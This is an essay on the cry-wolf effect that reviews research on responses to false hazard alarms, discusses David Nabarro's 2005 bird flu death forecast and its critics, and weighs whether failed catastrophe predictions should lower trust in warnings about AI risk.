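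Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found no link between a county's actual false-alarm rate for tornado warnings and whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to act. Respondents guessed that 39% of warnings were false, but the average in their counties was about 87%. Nearly a third lived where every tornado warning in five years had been a false alarm. Because rates were so high almost everywhere, the survey could easily have missed a difference in behavior between places with a 30% rate and places with an 80% rate.

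*Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* found a third pattern among 997 residents of Kyushu, Japan. Those who believed false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate, whatever the real rate was. The effect was weaker among people who felt pleased or relieved when a flood didn't come.

A single false alarm seems to do little damage. In October 2024 Israel's earthquake system mistook a planned military explosion for a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and alerted more than a million people. Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner (2026), in *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*, surveyed 1,043 people soon afterwards and found that most were still willing to follow such alerts, though they tolerated false earthquake alerts less than false missile alerts. Explaining the error probably helps. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss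 Considerations*, advises agencies that people usually still respond to later warnings if they understand why the alarm was false. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from research on hazard warnings generally.

Repeated alarms are more of a problem, even when accurate. *Civil Response to Government Alerts Declines During Russian Invasion of Ukraine* used phone data to track how quickly people moved after air-raid alerts. The response weakened over time, and the accuracy of the alerts could not explain the decline. The researchers attributed it to fatigue, and estimated that a sustained response could have prevented a further 8% to 15% of civilian casualties in the later periods. People can therefore stop responding to warnings without deciding that the warnings are wrong.

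The laboratory results are more consistent than the field results, as I would expect from the study designs. In an experiment, people learn within seconds whether each warning was right, and nothing else changes. Outside the laboratory, most people have only a vague idea of how often warnings fail, and places with many false alarms differ from others in many ways. The evidence suggests that the cry-wolf effect is real but usually small, and that it depends heavily on how people interpret the false alarm.

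### From local alarms to pandemics

It is unclear how far this applies to a warning like Nabarro's. A resident of Alabama may hear several tornado warnings a year, while few people hear more than a handful of pandemic warnings in their lives, so they have fewer chances to tire of the warnings or to see one come true. Nabarro was also mainly trying to persuade governments, which answer to voters and auditors for their spending. None of these experiments or surveys tested how finance ministries respond to false alarms.

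Some evidence suggests that people tolerate false alarms about rare dangers fairly well. Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, measured how much people would pay for warning signals. When the danger was unlikely, people did not lower their offers enough to account for the cost of false alarms. Reactions to volcano warnings also suggest this tolerance. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* reports that later reviewers judged the 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière in the Caribbean justified, although no major eruption followed, whereas officials who failed to warn before eruptions at Ontake in 2014 and Whakaari in 2019 faced lasting criticism.

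The French government ordered 94 million doses of vaccine for the 2009 flu pandemic, but fewer than one person in ten took it. Patrick Peretti-Watel and colleagues compared national surveys and found that the share of French adults with an unfavourable view of vaccination in general rose from under 10% in 2005 to 38% in 2010. The timing suggests that the pandemic contributed. But people also worried about the safety of a new vaccine and disliked how the government ran the campaign, and the surveys don't show how much of the change came from those complaints, from annoyance at a false alarm, or from the bird flu warnings of 2005.

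It is harder to show that these alarms left countries less ready for COVID-19. France had about a billion surgical masks in 2009 and little more than 100 million when COVID-19 arrived. Some French commentators blamed the ridicule ministers had faced for overreacting in 2009. Their explanation is plausible, but the government had also changed its policy on who should hold stocks and was trying to save money.

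Jody Lanard, a psychiatrist who works with Sandman on risk communication, argued that officials should warn anyway. Sandman conceded that it may then be harder to persuade people to heed later warnings. The experiments mostly support Lanard. In Hembach-Stunden and colleagues' experiment, a run of false alarms cut the response to the next warning by 8%. If the effect is similar for real warnings, an official who keeps quiet to protect their credibility gives up the whole response to this warning to save a small part of the response to a later one. The argument would fail if the loss of trust were much larger for pandemics, and games played for a few pounds can't rule that out.

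### The people who warn

False alarms can also discourage people from giving warnings. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, which found that people hesitate to warn about unlikely disasters because they expect blame if nothing happens.

In one study, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance that a new virus would emerge within three years and kill millions. They could recommend a $10 billion vaccine programme that would prevent all the harm. By the cost-loss rule, the programme is worthwhile if the virus would do more than $200 billion of damage. Two million deaths would reach that threshold if each life were valued at only $100,000. Willingness to warn averaged 5.25 out of 7 for anonymous experts and 4.56 for named ones, while concern about blame was 2.90 and 4.12 respectively. The prospect of blame made people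 more hesitant, but on average they still leaned towards warning.

Another study compared a 1% chance of a storm that would kill 100 million people with a 99% chance of one that would kill a million. The expected deaths are almost equal. Participants were slightly more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously about the unlikely storm (3.67 against 3.24). Caviola and colleagues found similar patterns among 498 elected local officials, who considered a loss of public revenue, and 500 AI researchers, who considered risks from their own field.

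All of this was hypothetical, and people may behave differently when their careers are at stake. But the fear of blame has some basis. In another of the studies, judges and lawyers thought a warning was less justified if the danger had not materialised, even though the person giving it could not have known the outcome. Nabarro's quick retreat from the 150 million figure also fits the pattern.

Caviola and colleagues found that when a danger failed to appear, people placed less blame on the person who had warned of it, and trusted them more, if that person had said how likely the danger was. This finding is more useful in Nabarro's case than their proposal for an anonymous system for expert warnings, which would not have helped him because his job was to warn in public.

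### Wording a worst case

Sandman gave similar advice in 2007. He thought officials should say both that a severe pandemic would be horrific and that it was unlikely. Nabarro had done only the first. With the historical rates that Sandman used, his statement could have gone like this:

> There will be another flu pandemic, but nobody knows when. Flu pandemics have come about three times a century, and most have been much milder than the one in 1918. Another as bad as that is unlikely, with odds of perhaps 1 in 500 in any year, or about 1 in 10 over the next fifty years. If it happened, it could kill as many as 150 million people. The bird flu virus in Asia may make the danger greater, but we don't know by how much. I think we should prepare, even though the disaster probably won't come in my lifetime.

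This wording keeps the figure of 150 million deaths but drops "almost certain" and "soon". A newspaper could still put that figure in a headline, but critics would find it much harder to cite the quiet years since 2005 as evidence of a failed prediction, because listeners would have been told to expect them.

People might hear "1 in 500" and stop listening. LeClerc notes that people sometimes treat probabilities near zero as no risk, and the students who made better use of the road forecasts were given much higher chances, between 8% and 51%. The rewritten statement therefore also gives the odds over fifty years, which are 1 in 10. The risk is the same, but people are more likely to act on that number.

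## Whether failed catastrophe warnings count against AI warnings

Critics who cite Nabarro's forecast usually list it with other scares. They conclude that people who predict catastrophes have a bad record, so the next prediction deserves less belief. Other writers now make the same argument against warnings that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, or even human extinction. None seems to mention Nabarro, so his forecast matters to the AI debate only as one example of a general pattern.

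### How the forecast became an example

In April 2010, ash from an Icelandic volcano closed much of Europe's airspace. In *This shutdown is about more than volcanic ash*, an essay for the online magazine Spiked, the sociologist Frank Furedi (2010) blamed officials who always imagine the worst case. Tim Black wrote a follow-up in the same magazine. Van Horn (2010) praised Black's article in a blog post on 26 May, *Prevention -- of What?*

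Black noted that the densest ash over Britain during the flight ban was a fortieth of the level that regulators later declared safe. He then turned to bird flu, in a passage Ridley reprinted in *Caution should be applied to predictions as well as to risks*. Black quoted Nabarro saying he was not at liberty to predict numbers and then giving a range of 5 to 150 million deaths, and joked that Nabarro should have kept his "estimating prowess enslaved". Only 498 people had caught the virus by then, and 294 of them had died.

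The joke is fair, but the numbers aren't comparable, because Nabarro's range was for a pandemic and those 294 deaths happened without one. The ash is a better example of excessive caution because it was already in the air, scientists could measure it, and, according to Van Horn, people in aviation had long known roughly how much was dangerous.

Matt Ridley, a British science writer, cited another scare. People had predicted hundreds of thousands of British deaths from the human form of mad cow disease, but the total stood at 168. He asked readers to treat extreme predictions with a little caution.

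Later in 2010, Black's passage came up on LessWrong, a forum whose members often discuss threats to human survival, in the comments under *Vote Qualifications, Not Issues*, a post about choosing politicians. One commenter argued that a consistent run of failed dire predictions is evidence of bias in the estimates, and that preparing for a 10% risk when the true risk is 1% wastes resources. Another replied that Nabarro had described a possibility and ABC News had reported it as a prediction.

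The second commenter was right about the death toll, but Nabarro had also said that a pandemic was "almost certain" soon and that H5N1 was "very likely" to be the cause. Black hadn't quoted those claims, which were Nabarro's worst errors. The first commenter's general point is sound, but testing it requires the probabilities that forecasters gave, and the commenter admitted that it would be difficult to prove rigorously.

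Ridley's *A history of failed predictions of doom*, written for Wired in 2012, is a much longer list that covers fifty years of warnings about chemicals, disease, population and resources. For bird flu he used WHO's range of 2 to 7.4 million deaths, not Nabarro's. He also quoted an unnamed UN official comparing the disease to global warming and AIDS combined, a comparison Nabarro had made to the BBC. Ridley wrote that bird flu had petered out by late 2007 after about 200 deaths, but deaths continued, and his *Too virulent to spread* (Ridley, 2013) gave the toll as 374.

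Ridley also said in 2012 that a new global pandemic was becoming less likely, and COVID-19 appeared seven years later. One pandemic doesn't refute a claim about a falling probability, just as one quiet decade doesn't refute a warning, but people who dismiss warnings can also be judged on their past predictions. Ridley was more careful in his 2013 article about a new bird flu that had killed more than 30 people. He said it would very probably not kill vast numbers, which has proved correct. He also acknowledged that a wolf does eventually come in the fable.

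All of these texts are about pandemics and other scares, not AI.

### The same argument about AI

James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies applies the argument to AI in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. He calls the idea that AI threatens human existence nonsense, and the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, including those over famine, overpopulation, peak oil and a pandemic. He says one pundit warned in 2019 of a pandemic that would quickly kill tens of millions, whereas COVID-19 killed 7 million over three years. But that figure includes only reported deaths. WHO's estimate of excess deaths is about three times as high, so Lewis has listed a roughly accurate warning as a failure.

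Pessimists Archive (2023), a project that collects old fears about new technology, compares Paul Ehrlich with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would soon starve. Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, wrote in Time in 2023 that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI, everyone on Earth will most likely die. Ehrlich's career shows that a confident, well-informed person can be wrong for decades, but his mistakes about food are poor evidence about AI. The comparison also borrows a more useful question from Stewart Brand, who once supported Ehrlich. Brand asked how many years the world has to go on before someone who predicted its end accepts that the reasoning was wrong.

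Ben Landau-Taylor makes a better case in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in April 2026. He argues that popular fears of technology destroying civilization began after the First World War and have followed much the same pattern since. In his account, intellectuals describe something that would end civilization if taken to an extreme, and their logic is usually sound. Some of them then vividly describe it happening within a decade or two, which requires much shakier assumptions. Journalists and activists spread this scenario without the caveats. After twenty or thirty years people lose interest, often without anyone having refuted the original argument.

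Landau-Taylor doesn't dispute that a superhuman AI could be dangerous. He objects to the leap from "possible in principle" to "happening soon", which he thinks rests on little more than a shared feeling among experts.

This is an inference from a reference class, which means judging a new case by how similar cases turned out. It can be set out as follows:

1. Since 1918, respected people have repeatedly predicted that some technology would soon destroy civilization.
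2. None of these predictions has come true.
3. Warnings about AI arise and spread in the same way.
4. So a warning about AI is probably wrong too, unless the evidence for it is much better than the evidence for the others.

The argument is reasonable, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Lewis or Pessimists Archive draws. Landau-Taylor discusses about eight earlier predictions, from interwar bombing to global warming. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from such a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. With no successes in eight cases, it gives the ninth a 1 in 10 chance. That is a good reason to doubt anyone certain of doom. But a 10% chance that civilization will end would be terrifying, and the record is too short to lower the figure much further on its own.

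### Which warnings to count

The calculation also assumes that all eight cases are failures, but several are not. Three concern the dangers of nuclear weapons, namely the explosions themselves, lasting radiation and nuclear winter. These were mostly forecasts of what would follow a large nuclear war. No such war has happened, so they are as untested as Nabarro's range for an H5N1 pandemic. Landau-Taylor gives separate reasons to doubt the radiation and winter scenarios. He notes, for example, that smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared from the upper atmosphere faster than the nuclear winter models implied. But these reasons concern the proposed mechanisms and don't depend on how many years have passed without a catastrophe.

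The interwar warnings are also hard to score because a prediction can be wrong as stated but still warn of a real disaster. Stanley Baldwin, the former British prime minister, said that the next war would wipe out European civilization, mainly from the air. The Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's population. Landau-Taylor counts Baldwin's prediction as a failure because civilization survived, and he is right about Baldwin's exact words. But ignoring Baldwin because earlier warnings had been wrong would still have been a terrible mistake.

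The record of predicted apocalypses is also subject to survivorship bias. If one of these predictions had come fully true, nobody would be left to record it, so any list of them will contain no successes, whether the risk was tiny or people have been lucky. People survive smaller disasters and can count them, and the record of those predictions is more mixed.

Kay's *How our leaders get to grips with a scare story* compares swine flu and the millennium bug with the credit boom of 2003 to 2007. Some people saw the danger of the boom but could not get the public or politicians to listen. Ridley was chairman of the British bank Northern Rock when it failed to foresee the crisis, and he told a parliamentary committee that the events had been "wholly unexpected". A LessWrong commenter used this to discredit him, which is an unfair way to attack his arguments about flu. But the episode does show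 how lists of false alarms mislead, because people remember widely publicized scares better than good warnings that nobody heeded.

Other warnings may not come true because people act on them. Landau-Taylor says that wealthy countries solved most of their pollution problem with filters, treatment plants and laws, and the people who raised the alarm presumably deserve some credit. But this defence is easy to abuse. Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, thinks fears of AI exterminating humanity resemble fears of the millennium bug, which was expected to make computers fail when the date changed to 2000. Companies and governments spent about $100 billion on repairs, but Pinker points out that many countries and small businesses did nothing and had no problems either. Comparing them with those that paid for repairs is the right kind of test, although some of them may have used software that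 others had already fixed.

Warnings can also be grouped by who gives them. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who writes about AI risk, looked into a venture capitalist's claim that people had once thought trains and electricity would end the world. She found Victorian doctors who feared that rail travel caused insanity, and New Yorkers frightened by deadly overhead wires, but no credible claims that either technology would end the world. When a man sued in 2008 to stop the Large Hadron Collider, fearing it would destroy the Earth, physicists overwhelmingly rejected his fears. By contrast, many leading experts share the concern about AI. Experts have rarely warned that their own technology could kill everyone, so this narrower class gives almost no statistical guidance. A broader class contains more cases, but they have less in common with AI.

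### How many false alarms are worth it

Katja Grace, an AI researcher known for surveying others in the field about when they expect superhuman AI, accepts that most warnings will fail but argues that many are still worth giving. She writes that if losing the flock is a hundred times worse than a false alarm, preventing the loss is worth up to ninety-nine false alarms.

The cost-loss rule can be applied to the shepherd who cries wolf. Suppose losing the flock would cost the villagers 100 times as much as responding to an alarm. If responding always saves the flock, they should respond whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1%. At exactly 1%, they break even, with an average of ninety-nine false alarms for each real wolf. If responding saves the flock only half the time, the threshold doubles to 2% and the acceptable number of false alarms falls to forty-nine for each real wolf.

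One of Grace's readers objected that alarms also burden the shepherd's neighbours. Suppose a wolf attack would be a hundred times as bad for the shepherd as raising an alarm, but only ten times as bad for the neighbours as climbing the hill. A 5% chance of a wolf would then justify the alarm for the shepherd but not the climb for the neighbours. After enough such alarms, they will stay at home even when there is a wolf.

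The objection is serious for AI, because people risk little by issuing a warning, but the response could do great harm to others. Pessimists Archive argues that slowing AI would kill people by delaying new drugs. Pinker adds that false alarms can themselves be catastrophic. Fear of a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles helped set off the 1960s arms race, and fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons served to justify the 2003 invasion.

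These examples are consistent with Grace's rule, but they show that the cost of acting on a warning depends on the response, so each response needs its own calculation. Testing a model for dangerous abilities before release is fairly cheap and could be worthwhile at a low probability of disaster. Halting all advanced AI research would cost far more, so justifying it would take a higher probability of disaster or stronger evidence that a halt would work.

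The rule also becomes hard to use when the loss is human extinction. If the loss is large enough, the rule justifies almost any precaution, however unlikely the danger. Van Horn made this complaint about the flight ban, comparing precautionary policy to Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward justifies belief in God. To avoid this, people who use the rule need a probability they can defend, and must count the disasters a precaution might cause as well as those it might prevent. Grace knows that people could use her argument to excuse an alarmist forever. She proposes keeping detailed records of people's predictions and scoring them, much as Stertenbrink wanted for flu.

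### The drug that was safe until it wasn't

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gives a different reply in an essay read on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024). He imagines a doctor who warns a patient not to take 100 mg of an experimental drug because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor then warns against 250 mg and later 500 mg, and the patient is fine each time. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander concludes that when something will eventually happen, repeated warnings that it might happen now are not failed predictions just because it hasn't happened yet.

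A numerical example shows what is right about this. Suppose the doctor starts with five equally likely possibilities: the drug becomes lethal at 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 mg, or it is safe at all four doses. The 100 mg dose has a 20% chance of killing the patient. Each time the patient survives, the doctor rules out one possibility and spreads the probability evenly over the rest. The chance that the next dose kills rises to 25%, then 33%, then 50%. So the doctor should worry more about each new dose, even though all the earlier ones were harmless.

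But the probability that the drug is safe at every dose rises by the same steps, from 20% to 50%. The safe doses were evidence of safety, as the patient thought, but not enough to justify doubling the dose. If the patient had kept taking 100 mg, each safe dose would have been a good reason to expect the next to be safe.

As with the H5N1 forecasts, a miss counts more against a confident warning than against a cautious one. An AI researcher who said an early chatbot would probably kill everyone should lose credibility, but the claim that the danger grows with each more capable model has not yet been tested.

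Alexander's example also assumes what sceptics dispute, that a lethal dose exists and the patient is moving towards it. This is easy to accept for drugs, since almost anything is poisonous in a large enough quantity, but for AI it needs a separate argument. Developers may also learn from the faults of weaker models how to make stronger ones safe, which has no equivalent in the doctor's story.

### The search for failed AI predictions

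If AI researchers have often cried wolf, there should be many dated predictions that failed. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, has said that people are discounting AI warnings because new systems keep coming out without ending the world. Hastings-Woodhouse examined several accusations of crying wolf and found that none cited a specific prediction of catastrophe that had proved false. She then asked for examples on Twitter and received none that met this standard.

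Hastings-Woodhouse did find some mistakes. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit, put models trained with as few as 10²³ computing operations in a category that it said could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Companies had already released models trained with more computation than that without disaster. Hastings-Woodhouse calls this a bad threshold for regulation, not a failed prediction, because a rule can guard against a small risk. Her logic is sound, but someone who keeps hearing that models of a certain size need emergency rules will reasonably infer that they are dangerous.

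Fewer than 10,000 people saw her request, and she acknowledges that her followers mostly share her views. Her standard for a failed prediction is also high, since a warning without a date or probability cannot count as one, and Yudkowsky generally refuses to give dates. Pessimists Archive quotes one partial exception, his remark that children conceived in 2022 had only "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. Those children will start kindergarten around 2028. Even this statement is nearly impossible to score, because it would be consistent with all of them being alive and well. The lack of failed predictions is therefore weaker evidence of good judgement than it appears.

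Hastings-Woodhouse's own answer to Brand's question is that it will be fair to say the AI safety community cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared by about 2035. She worries that the community could lose credibility before then. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI companies, have voiced similar worries about very short timelines.

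The scenario *AI 2027* shows how this could happen. Its authors, according to Palladium, thought 2027 was the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. But their median estimates ran from 2028 to 2032, so they thought it at least as likely to arrive after 2027 as by then. They have since added a clarification at the top, but many people will remember only the title. People likewise repeated Nabarro's figure of 150 million deaths without its qualifications.

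### Where the comparison with flu breaks down

Flu pandemics have occurred about three times a century, so anyone can check "almost certain" against the historical record. AI has never caused a catastrophe of the kind these warnings describe, so there is no historical rate to check them against. Pinker says that a probability for such an event essentially shows how confident the assessor is. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor likewise argue that there is no suitable reference class for human extinction caused by AI, and that governments should not base policy on estimates of its probability.

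Their criticism applies to low estimates as much as to high ones. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million has no more data than someone who says 10%. The criticism also undermines the argument from failed apocalypses, an attempt to find a base rate for AI in the history of other technologies. Landau-Taylor is open to the same objection, since he dismisses expert forecasts of superhuman AI as uninformative. If he is right, the forecasts give no reason to expect it either soon or late.

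The other large difference is that the risk of a flu pandemic stays roughly steady from year to year, while AI systems keep becoming more capable. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.1% this year and will double every year. The chance of avoiding one is then 97% over the first five years but only 29% over the next five. Five quiet years would be almost no evidence of whether this forecaster was right, because someone who thought there was no risk at all would have expected nearly the same thing. A long quiet period is much stronger evidence about flu, because the risk is steady.

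But anyone can invent a curve like this, and it would protect a foolish forecast just as well as a good one. The forecaster should therefore have to predict something that others can check before the catastrophe. For H5N1, the obvious sign is growing clusters of people who caught the virus from each other, and investigators have looked for them since 1997 without finding sustained spread. For AI, the forecaster could say which dangerous abilities a model will have by a given year, or how often it will disobey instructions in tests. If these signs don't appear on time, the forecaster should lower the estimate, even though nobody expected a catastrophe yet.
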